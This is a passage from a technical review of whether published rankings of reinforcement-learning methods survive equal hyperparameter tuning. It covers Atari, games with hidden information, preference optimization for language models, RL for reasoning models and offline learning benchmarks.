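| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With a shared setting and only three runs per setting in step 1, the overall order of the methods was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took 1,762 hours of processor time in total, against 2,208 for per-environment tuning with ten runs. This comparison somewhat favors the benchmark, because it was judged on a single order, averaged over six tasks, and used 250 new runs of each chosen setting. The per-environment papers were judged on their order for each task, based on the tuning runs alone. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is less consistent about individual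 tasks.

Pooling runs across environments still helps when choosing a setting, since three runs in each of six environments give 18 runs per setting. With ten or fewer seeds, tuning DQN separately for each environment lost several times as much performance from picking the wrong setting as tuning one shared setting did.

Patterson and colleagues also used the benchmark to settle a disagreement about DDPG, a method that explores by adding random noise to its continuous actions. Some researchers had used noise that drifts gradually, and others had used independent noise at each step. The two versions performed about equally well over 28 simulated control tasks, with 36 settings and 30 final runs per task. Drifting noise did better on 10 tasks, but by a large margin on only one.

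### Tuning on a subset of environments

Tuning on a few environments and reporting results on all of them saves computing time, and early Atari researchers recommended tuning on five games. In Patterson and colleagues' simulations, this approach made rankings much less stable. When each simulated paper tuned on two randomly chosen tasks with three seeds, only about 40% of the papers had the correct ranking. Even with 100 seeds and tuning on four of the six tasks, the results did not reliably separate QLearning from ESARSA. DQN's average score on Lunar Lander could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which tasks were used to tune it.

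Castro nevertheless recommends separate games for tuning and evaluation. Choosing a setting on all six tasks shows how well one setting can do on those six, but all six influenced the choice. Only separate environments show how a setting does on a task that played no part in choosing it, which is why M's score drops to 0.25 in the example. The simulations suggest that ranking methods this way requires many tuning environments or repeated splits.

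### Whether the best settings stay the best on Atari

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked which hyperparameters need new values when other parts of the setup change. They tested two relatives of DQN, DER and DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games, training each agent separately on 400,000 and 40 million frames of play. The study took about 108,000 runs, with five seeds for each combination of settings.

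Their consistency score works on one hyperparameter at a time. It ranks the m values of the hyperparameter in each situation, such as each game, and gives values averaged ranks if their results overlap. For each value v, it takes the gap between the best and worst rank R(v), divides it by the largest possible gap, and averages over the values:

$$\text{THC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\frac{\max R(v)-\min R(v)}{m-1}$$

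A score of 0 means the ranks never change, and a higher score means less consistency. If M's three settings are three values of one hyperparameter, their ranks are 1, 3 and 2 in environment 1 and 3, 1 and 2 in environment 2. The ranks differ by 2, 2 and 0, and the score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67.

Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but not from the small data budget to the large one. The best value of the optimizer's ε was below 0.00015 with little data and 0.015 with more. Updating the network after every step was best at the small budget, but updating every sixth step was much better at the large one. The narrowest convolutional layers were the worst at the small budget and the best at the large one. A comparison at one budget is therefore of little use for choosing settings at another. The dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow had already suggested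 this, because Rainbow's losing settings had been chosen for 200 million frames rather than the 400,000 used in the comparison.

The best settings varied most from game to game. At the large budget, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst on nearly all the other games. A discount factor of 0.99 was best for DER on 12 games and worst on Private Eye. On Gopher, DER's score was about 28 times as high when it used one step of reward instead of ten before relying on its own estimates.

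The scores exaggerate how much more the rankings change between games than between agents. Each score uses the gap between a value's best and worst rank, which tends to grow with the number of rankings. If five values were ranked at random, the score would average 0.4 across two agents but almost 1 across 26 games. The scores between agents were all below 0.5, which is weak evidence of agreement when chance alone would average 0.4. Overlapping results from only five seeds also lower the scores. It is fairer to compare the scores between agents with those between data budgets, since each involves two rankings. For differences between games, the individual reversals are better evidence than the scores.

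Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that a single set of hyperparameter choices "will never suffice" for strong performance in all environments. An experiment on two closely related agents cannot establish this, because other methods might adapt better to differences between environments.

### Methods that claim to need only one setting

DreamerV3, a model-based method, is the best-known attempt to avoid retuning for each environment. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. DreamerV3 beat specialised methods that other researchers had tuned for particular benchmarks. It also beat PPO with a single setting chosen to do well across all the domains.

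Several of DreamerV3's techniques replace a choice that users would otherwise make for each environment. One compresses large numbers:

$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

A logarithmic transform turns a reward of 10 into 2.4 and one of 10,000 into 9.2, so the same learning rate can work for small and large rewards. Another method divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, unless that distance is below 1. If returns span 2,000 points in one game and 20 in another, both span about 1 after the division, and one entropy weight can suit both. The lower limit prevents the agent from magnifying noise when rewards are rare.

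Adkins and colleagues tested versions of these techniques in PPO and found that they did not reduce Φ, so the techniques may not make every method easier to tune. This result is weaker evidence against DreamerV3 itself, a different algorithm designed for much more varied tasks.

A fixed configuration is still the result of tuning. Hafner and colleagues report that they tried several other ways of controlling exploration and found no hyperparameters for them that were stable across domains, which means they used results from several domains to design their method. The method's published scores are closer to shared-setting scores than to scores on unseen environments.

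*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) describes DreamerV3's hyperparameters as fixed except for network size and the amount of training per step of experience. It reports an extensive search over DreamerV3's settings to get a strong baseline on nine memory tasks, in which larger networks earned more reward. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drone navigation with a similar method, changing the network sizes altered the model's prediction error by about 20%, compared with less than 5% for changing the random seed.

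Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using each method's default setting, as chosen by its inventors, on 118 environments. These came from four benchmarks: Gym locomotion, Atari, and two versions of 28 control tasks, one using joint positions and speeds as input and the other using images. DreamerV3 came first on Atari. On Gym it did worse than TD3, an older method designed for that kind of task, and it failed to learn the control tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. The 28 control tasks combine those used by the developers of DreamerV3 and of a rival method, so some may not have been used in developing DreamerV3.

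Their own method, MR.Q, learns to predict the next state and reward but, unlike DreamerV3, does not train its policy on simulated experience. With one setting, it came first on both versions of the control tasks, finished slightly behind the leader on Gym, and scored below DreamerV3 on Atari. The same caution applies to these results, because its inventors looked for design choices that worked well across the benchmarks they then reported results on.

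Their tests of MR.Q's design show how tuning on one benchmark can mislead. Replacing its method of predicting rewards with an ordinary squared error raised the average Gym score by 0.10 but lowered the Atari score by 0.79, though the uncertainty interval for the Gym gain includes zero. (A score of 1 means TD3's level on Gym and human level on Atari.) A researcher who tested only on Gym would probably have adopted the change without seeing how much it lowered the Atari score.

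More papers are using one setting for all environments. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) used one configuration, based on DreamerV3's, for all its benchmarks. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) also used the same hyperparameter values in every environment, but a single level of exploration noise that worked well in all of them was hard to find. The paper instead decreased the noise during training, so that each run passes through many levels.

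### Methods that are meant to be tuned

A method's inventors may intend some hyperparameters, such as the discount factor or ADVISOR's α, to change with the task. Weihs and colleagues set α by hand for each of their larger tasks. Requiring one value for every task then tests the method in a way that nobody would use it. For someone who has one task and enough compute to run the search, the relevant score is M's 0.95 with tuning for each environment, rather than its 0.7 with one shared setting.

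The strength of this objection depends on how often users can tune. If someone can tune on a fraction f of their tasks and uses the shared setting on the rest, M averages 0.95f + 0.7(1 − f), which exceeds N's 0.8 when f is above 0.4.

If a method's designers know how a hyperparameter should change with the task, they can build that rule into the method. DreamerV3 does this by rescaling returns, and the rule counts as part of the shared setting. If nobody can state such a rule, users have to find the right value by trial and error, and a comparison should account for the tuning this takes.

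Stating the conditions in advance also helps. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses an optimizer contest whose "self-tuning" rules require one configuration to succeed on all nine tasks, so entrants know that they cannot adjust their method for each task. In reinforcement learning, a researcher who has run every setting in every environment can calculate both the per-environment and single-setting scores without further searching, and needs new runs only to re-test the winning settings.

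## Whether rankings survive equal tuning in online learning, games and language models

Re-tuning the losing method in a published comparison may reverse the ranking, close the gap or leave the ranking unchanged. Counting such cases would not show how often published rankings are wrong, because researchers mostly re-tune a baseline when they already suspect that it could do better. They probably also write fewer papers about rankings that held, so those cases deserve particular attention.

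### SimPLe and Rainbow on Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next frames and then trains a PPO policy inside that learned simulation. After 100,000 steps in the real game, or about two hours of play, SimPLe outscored Rainbow and PPO on most of the 26 Atari games tested.

Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for the comparison. They searched over five hyperparameters, whose listed values make 96 combinations, and trained five agents per combination. But the search used only Pong and ran for a million steps, ten times as long as the comparison. The winning setting scored 20.6 on Pong after a million steps, close to the maximum of 21. After 100,000 steps it scored −19.5, barely better than random play at −20.4, while SimPLe averaged 12.8.

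Under the winning setting, the agent starts learning after 20,000 steps and then updates its network every fourth step, so a run of 100,000 steps allows only 20,000 updates. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) changed only three values in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* They started learning after 1,600 steps, updated at every step, and counted 20 steps of reward instead of 3 before relying on the network's estimates. With these changes, Rainbow made about 98,000 updates in 100,000 steps. Over five seeds, it matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, finished about 25% ahead and won on 17 of the 26 games. The team had not tuned exhaustively and expected more tuning to improve the results.

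This looks like a weak reversal, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about one time in six if each game were a coin toss. The SimPLe scores also came from the first version of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe and counted 13 wins for each side, both against this Rainbow and against another team's re-tuned version. Castro's description of the re-tuned Rainbow as significantly stronger therefore fits only the first version of SimPLe.

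The search budgets behind the final tie were also unequal. Kaiser and colleagues ran eight versions of SimPLe on the evaluation games, and the scores in their comparison came from a version whose simulation had trained five times as long as in their other experiments.

The dispute is now outdated because newer agents exceed human performance after the same 100,000 steps. The re-tuned Rainbow is still a common baseline under the name Data Efficient Rainbow, although Obando-Ceron and colleagues list it with 10 steps of reward instead of 20. They also say the agent's settings may fit the short benchmark too closely.

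### Policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information

PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts action probabilities directly to raise the expected return. Yu and colleagues (2022) showed that it works well in cooperative games with several players, a result they called surprising in their paper's title. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested it in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, where many specialists expected it to fail.

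In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains against itself and leans towards rock will learn to prefer paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may never settle. Researchers therefore built methods on three older procedures from game theory. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. Double oracle trains it against the best mixture of earlier ones. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each action would have done in each situation, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

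Rudolph and colleagues scored policies by exploitability, which is what a perfect opponent would win against them on average when playing each side half the time. If J is the first player's expected return and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, then

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0. Head-to-head results are harder to interpret because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A.

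Calculating exploitability exactly takes a lot of computation, because the calculation must cover every situation a player could face. Many earlier studies therefore measured it on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with 936 situations. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that calculates it exactly in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with 6 to 27 million situations. Their five games were Liar's Dice, hidden-move versions of Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Hex, and a variant of each hidden-move game in which a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn.

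They put seven algorithms through the same procedure in each game:

1. Draw 50 settings, mostly by multiplying default values by random powers of two.
2. Train each setting for 10 million steps with each of three seeds.
3. Take the five settings with the lowest average exploitability and train each again with ten fresh seeds.

The search took 5,250 runs and the re-test took 1,750, and together they used more than 345,000 processor hours. All the algorithms used the same network size and optimizer.

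| Algorithm | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Generic policy gradient | Best overall, and roughly level with one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient adapted to these games | Close in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close in some games, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly poor, but sometimes found perfect play in Hex with hidden moves |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Far behind in every game |

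Matches between the trained policies had similar results. PPO had appeared in this literature only as a weak baseline, so these results reversed its standing relative to the specialised methods. Selection bias cannot explain the result, because the pattern held on the fresh seeds.

A 2023 paper introduced MMD, a policy-gradient method with an extra term that limits the size of each update, and reported good results in such games. MMD did well again in the later comparison, but its apparent advantage over PPO disappeared.

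### Why PPO may have been under-tuned

Rudolph and colleagues suggest reasons for PPO's earlier poor results. Tuning takes a lot of computation, and researchers gain little from reporting a strong baseline. Those who believed that PPO could not work in these games may have stopped tuning when the first results agreed with them. Many also judged settings by head-to-head matches, which makes it harder to tell which setting is better.

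The most specific reason concerns the entropy bonus, which gave the best average results at weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A search centred on 0.01 must try values at least five times higher to reach the best range, and a search that multiplies a default of 0 by powers of two tests only 0, however many trials it runs.

Rudolph and colleagues avoided this problem by centring the entropy range for all three generic methods on the value from the 2023 MMD paper. That paper had tested MMD on two of the same five games, so the generic methods benefited from some earlier testing that is not included in the count of 50 settings. Rudolph and colleagues centred the specialised methods' ranges on defaults from public code, which may suit other games.

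The researchers had also predicted that the specialised methods would lose, and they published their tuning results so that readers could check how they had treated them. They list further limits:

- Four of the five games are similar to one another.
- The study includes only one algorithm from each of the three game-theoretic families, and dozens of variants exist.
- Good settings for the losing methods may lie far from the defaults, or require changes to several defaults at once.
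- The search did not vary choices between categories, such as the type of a component.
- In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer comparison could end differently.

The study is therefore strong evidence that earlier papers understated PPO's performance, and weaker evidence that the specialised approaches are worse in general. ESCHER could still have a good setting that random search over these ranges would rarely find.

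### Learning from preferences

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. It is often trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model, and many variants have followed, often with claims of better results.

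Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven of these variants in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In each main experiment, they tried at least 24 settings per method, combining at least six values of β, which scales the model's preference, with four learning rates. Every method started from a model already trained on example answers.

The methods fall into two groups. Let s_w be the model's score for the better answer and s_l its score for the worse one, and let σ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Typical losses for the two groups are

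$$\text{pairwise: } -\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)\qquad \text{pointwise: } -\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down. With β = 1 and scores of 5 and 3, the pairwise loss is 0.13, so it pushes the scores apart only weakly. The pointwise loss is 3.06 because the worse answer still has a positive score.

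On a simple summarisation task with a model of 3 billion parameters, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. GPT-4o judged 500 comparisons per method, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points and the order of the seven is not very reliable. With the same model, the methods also showed no clear separation on a harder set of instructions, and most of the claimed differences between them had disappeared.

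With larger models, pairwise methods did rank above pointwise ones. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the four pointwise methods scored 13.5 to 17.3. On Mistral 7B, which is from a different model family, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on all three measures. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the two groups were just as separate when the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were averaged over each method's three best settings, so a single lucky setting cannot explain the difference.

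Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether randomly dividing the eight methods into two groups of four would separate the scores as well as dividing them by family did. None of the other 69 possible divisions did, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. This ranking of one family above the other is the clearest in these language-model studies to survive tuning. However, the earlier papers had mostly claimed that individual methods were best, and those claims did not survive.

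Tuning alone did not close one of the vanished gaps. ORPO, a pairwise method, originally combined training on example answers and preferences in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched up to 24 settings of this version, and it won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When they split the training into two stages and dropped one term from the loss, ORPO reached 24.1%. Adding a hyperparameter, β, gave ORPO another 3.5 points in the main experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model.

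### Re-testing released reasoning models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested models that other groups had released, all under the same conditions. They did not retrain any of them, so the study compares each method at only one hyperparameter setting.

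The original papers used very different test conditions. Some limited answers to about 3,000 tokens and others to 32,768. Some scored a single attempt per problem and others averaged the scores of 64 attempts. They also used different settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is.

The seed and temperature used to generate answers can easily affect scores more than the choice between two training methods. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Across nine models, changing only the seed moved scores on this test by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least ten seeds and using each model's best temperature, which should be chosen on separate problems to avoid selection bias.

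Under equal conditions, reinforcement learning added little or nothing to small models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. The reported gains were all within the range of chance variation in the starting model's scores. Reinforcement learning helped models without that earlier training, but they often still did worse than versions trained to follow instructions. The gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, persisted across benchmarks.

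This is better evidence for the ranking of the released models than for the ranking of the training methods, because each model comes from one training run with one setting. A different learning rate or a longer run might have produced a larger gain.

### Comparing training methods at larger scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did retrain models, at a cost of more than 400,000 hours on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They started from a method close to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's:

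$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer gets a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The size of the update also depends on a ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the answer was generated. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, clips this ratio, so tokens whose probability has already changed a lot can stop contributing to the update. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing.

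Methods that learn fast early may stop improving sooner, so Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run. If R₀ is the starting score and C the computing time used, the score is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

A is the score the run approaches in the long term, C_mid is the computing time at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 0.25 and both have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 4,000 GPU-hours the first leads 0.53 to 0.48, and after 16,000 the second leads 0.60 to 0.55. Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings in real runs where, for example, small batches and short answers did better early and worse later.

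In the first round of experiments, which changed one part of the starting method at a time, GSPO and CISPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and swapped its parts, one at a time, for the original versions, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Replacing CISPO with DAPO left the ceiling about the same, though CISPO still learned somewhat faster (B, which measures learning speed, was 2.01 against 1.77). Most of the earlier gap between CISPO and DAPO therefore depended on the rest of the recipe.

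Several other differences between published methods also had little effect. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within each group, other recipes divide by the spread within the whole batch, and a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide at all. All three performed similarly, whereas normalising advantages had clearly raised PPO's tuned score in Adkins and colleagues' robot tasks.

Khatri and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar maximum performance to CISPO, but they prefer CISPO because its results depend less on where the importance-sampling ratio is capped.

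### What large training runs leave untested

Rudolph and colleagues' 7,000 runs took about 49 processor hours each. Khatri and colleagues used a similar total number of hours on much more expensive hardware, but that total would cover only 25 runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Testing one method with 50 settings and three seeds at that length would take 2.4 million GPU-hours, six times what their whole study used. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as much as DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero.

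At this scale nobody can measure a score distribution or draw a best-of-k curve. Researchers tune in short runs and use the best values in the long one. The fitted curves make this safer, because they can identify a setting that improves slowly at first but levels off at a high score. In most of the long experiments, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 8,000 well. But this checks the forecast only for settings they ran, so it gives no information about settings that nobody tried.

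Seed noise is also hard to measure. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times and used the spread, about ±0.02 in the ceiling, as the margin of error for comparing other runs. With three runs, and assuming normal noise, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is half to six times the observed one. Other methods may also be noisier than ScaleRL.

Interactions between components are also hard to test. ScaleRL combines eight choices, so trying every combination of new and original versions would take 256 runs, or about 4 million GPU-hours at full length. Replacing one component at a time shows whether the recipe depends on it, but not whether a quite different combination would do better. Khatri and colleagues mention one candidate, LitePPO, a simpler combination that beat GRPO and DAPO in another group's smaller experiments.

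### Implementation differences as a rival explanation

Two programs that implement the same method with the same listed settings can score differently, and readers may mistake the gap for a difference between methods or an effect of tuning. Implementations can differ in many ways. One guide that Obando-Ceron and colleagues cite describes 37 implementation details of PPO alone.

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and a training episode can end either when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can change DQN's performance considerably. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, end the episode at the first lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium wait for the end of the game. If researchers run a new method in one library and copy the baseline's score from a paper that used another, they may therefore be comparing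 agents trained under different rules.

Language-model training systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and rounding makes the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.020 and the training program gives it 0.025, the ratio ρ is 1.25 even though the model has not changed. With a clipping limit of 1.2, that token contributes nothing to the update if the answer was correct.

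Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision in both programs, which raised the starting method's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain of more than four times their margin of error. A search over learning rates or clipping limits would not have included this change. It made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model but helped on a larger one. Losses like DAPO's gained the most from it, so comparing them with CISPO at low precision partly tests how sensitive each loss is to rounding errors.

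Implementation can affect a model's score even after training has ended. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the old and new settings in the same program, where any difference beyond seed noise comes from tuning. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for Rainbow and found that the original settings did worse than their three new values, so the improvement came from tuning. Their comparison with SimPLe is less controlled because they took SimPLe's score from Kaiser and colleagues' paper.

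Rudolph and colleagues took most of their algorithms from public code and checked the parts they rewrote. Their version of NFSP reproduced known results on Leduc hold'em. Their version of MMD reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14 and 0.20 on two games, compared with published values of 0.15 and 0.20. Their MMD program is their PPO program with one extra term, so few code differences can affect the comparison between MMD and PPO. Comparisons with NFSP and PSRO are less controlled, because those two programs train a separate network for each player, while the other five train one network for both players.

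## Whether rankings survive equal tuning in offline and imitation learning

Offline and imitation methods learn from recorded data, so researchers can train every method on the same recordings. Rankings can still change with the hyperparameters and the choice of recordings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi et al., 2026) covers both. The team used nearly a million GPU-hours to tune ten methods on 57 continuous-control datasets and five of those methods on 57 Atari datasets.

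| Method | How it learns | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Copies the recorded actions | 22,800 |
| Filtered cloning | Does the same after dropping the recordings with the lowest returns | 22,800 |
| Decision Transformer (DT) | Predicts actions from recent history and a requested return | 22,800 |
| CQL | Lowers value estimates for actions outside the data | 21,421 |
| BCQ | Picks the highest-valued action among those close to the data | 20,087 |
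| ReBRAC | Penalises the policy and the critic for leaving the data | 11,401 |
| IQL | Estimates values from recorded actions only | 11,302 |
| ACT | Copies short sequences of actions | 10,830 |
| Diffusion Policy | Produces action sequences by removing noise step by step | 10,590 |
| VQ-BeT | Copies actions using a learned set of typical movements | 8,833 |

For each method and dataset, Omi and colleagues ran up to 200 trials, some by random search and some with the adaptive method TPE. They scored each trial by running its final policy for 100 episodes, on a scale where 0 is the average return from random actions and 1 is the average return in the recordings. A method's tuned score on a dataset is the mean score of its top quarter of trials. To combine datasets, they report the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1.

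### Rankings that changed

The clearest reversal is between IQL and BCQ. Omi and colleagues ran the original code for five methods on 49 of the continuous-control datasets, using the hyperparameters each method's inventors recommended or the closest available ones. BCQ scored higher than IQL. After tuning, IQL scored higher on both summary measures across the same 49 datasets, so the choice of data cannot explain the change.

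Plain cloning also rose, from near the bottom of earlier leaderboards to around the middle in continuous control. One earlier leaderboard, from the offline-methods library *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), covered 30 datasets and mostly used the settings chosen by each method's inventors. On it, cloning placed eighth of ten overall and last on the locomotion tasks.

Better tuning may have helped cloning, but the two studies also used different data. Some of CORL's locomotion datasets mix good and mediocre behavior, and cloning copies both. On one such Hopper dataset, plain cloning scored 52, while cloning only the best tenth of the recordings scored 111. Each locomotion dataset in JumpStart comes from a single policy, so cloning has much less bad behavior to copy.

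The scoring also differs. On JumpStart's scale, cloning scores about 1 if it matches the recordings, however mediocre they are, and doing better adds little to the summary measures. On a dataset of mediocre pole-balancing, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC each scored 11.1 and cloning scored 1.6. The optimality gap counts no shortfall for any of the four, and the interquartile mean excludes each method's highest quarter of scores. Improving on the recordings is a main purpose of offline reinforcement learning, so this scoring probably favours cloning.

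No method won everywhere. ACT came first in continuous control overall, but the leader varied between groups of datasets:

| Datasets | Number | Leader by interquartile mean | Leader's score | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 28 | IQL | at least 1.035 | 1.020 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | DT | 0.747 | 0.573 |
| PointMaze | 8 | BCQ | 0.283 | 0.188 |
| AntMaze | 6 | ACT | 0.878 | 0.222 |
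| Kitchen | 3 | ACT | 2.129 | 1.735 |
| Atari, after filtering | 52 | Filtered cloning | 0.986 | 0.953 |

Several of these leads are small compared with their uncertainty. On Atari, the 95% intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each score, so filtered cloning is not clearly better than plain cloning or CQL, which scored 0.911. BCQ clearly failed on Atari, scoring 0.052. The Atari recordings also suit cloning, because a single expert policy generated all the data for each game.

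### How much tuning the rankings needed

Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. In continuous control, the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. On Atari, it was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, although the best scores kept rising.

A search can find a good setting for every method before it can rank them, because the leading methods score so similarly. Omi and colleagues compared the ranking from each shorter search with the ranking from all 200 trials. At 200 trials the ranking is compared with itself, so the perfect agreement there cannot show whether a second search of 200 trials would produce the same order.

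Settings mattered more than seeds in 92% of method-dataset pairs, and in 83% after outlying settings were removed. The share also depends on the ranges searched. Most learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.01, and a narrower range would probably have reduced the variation between settings. Within the top quarter, settings and seeds mattered about equally, so extra seeds are as useful there as extra settings.

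Omi and colleagues also looked for better defaults. They took the best tenth of trials from other environments and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. They tested these defaults with six methods on 25 held-out environments:

| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Existing library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults transferred from other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
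| Full tuning on the target | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults recovered about half of the benefit of tuning without any trials on the target environment. The old library defaults were surprisingly poor. For each hyperparameter, Omi and colleagues marked out the region containing 80% of the good values. A random draw from the search space landed in that region 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the method, and the library defaults landed there 33% to 63% of the time, so for at least one method the default was a worse guess than a random value.

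These figures are good evidence that untuned methods perform well below what they can do. But the figures pool all six methods, so they don't show whether their ranking changes between default settings and full tuning.

A small search can also favour some methods, depending on which hyperparameters it tunes. Omi and colleagues found that in continuous control, the learning rate mattered most for ACT and VQ-BeT, the discount factor for BCQ, the network's width for DT, and the penalty on the policy for ReBRAC. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore help ACT more than BCQ. They measured importance by rank correlation, which can understate the importance of a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of its range.

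### Checks on JumpStart's results

Omi and colleagues ran IQL and BCQ with published settings in the inventors' original code, but ran the tuned versions in a shared library, so some of the reversal could come from differences in the code. They limited this risk by changing only how the original code loaded data, built environments and evaluated policies.

CQL came last in continuous control. Its original code, run with the published settings, performed about as well as the tuned library version, so a fault in the library is unlikely to explain CQL's low rank.

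Lucky seeds are a second concern, but they explain little of the final order. When Omi and colleagues ran five new seeds for each method and dataset at its 95th-percentile setting, the ranking was almost the same. The check was needed because, even if every setting were equally good, the top quarter of single-seed trials would average 1.27 standard deviations of seed noise above the true score.

That check cannot detect badly chosen search ranges, because both rankings come from the same search. In the running example, method A's top-quarter mean is 77.5 and method B's is 50. Halving B's range raises its mean to 80, which puts B ahead of A, while doubling the range lowers B's mean to 35. The adaptive trials probably reduce this effect but do not remove it.

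To check whether the search ranges were too narrow, Omi and colleagues counted the trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range. For the median method, the share of such trials differed by only 0.1 percentage points between its best tenth of trials and all its trials. For CQL, however, the share rose from 78.5% of all trials to 83.3% of the best tenth.

CQL had ten hyperparameters, and just one of them could produce a rise of that size if its best values fell near an edge of its range 30% of the time instead of the expected 10%. CQL might therefore do somewhat better with a wider range. The check has no result for Diffusion Policy, the other weak method in continuous control, although training it three times as long helped little.

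None of these checks covers choosing settings without the true reward. A full search used 20,000 test episodes for each method and dataset, so the tuned rankings apply to people who can run that many, and the transferred defaults are more useful to everyone else.

### How much of ReBRAC's lead came from tuning

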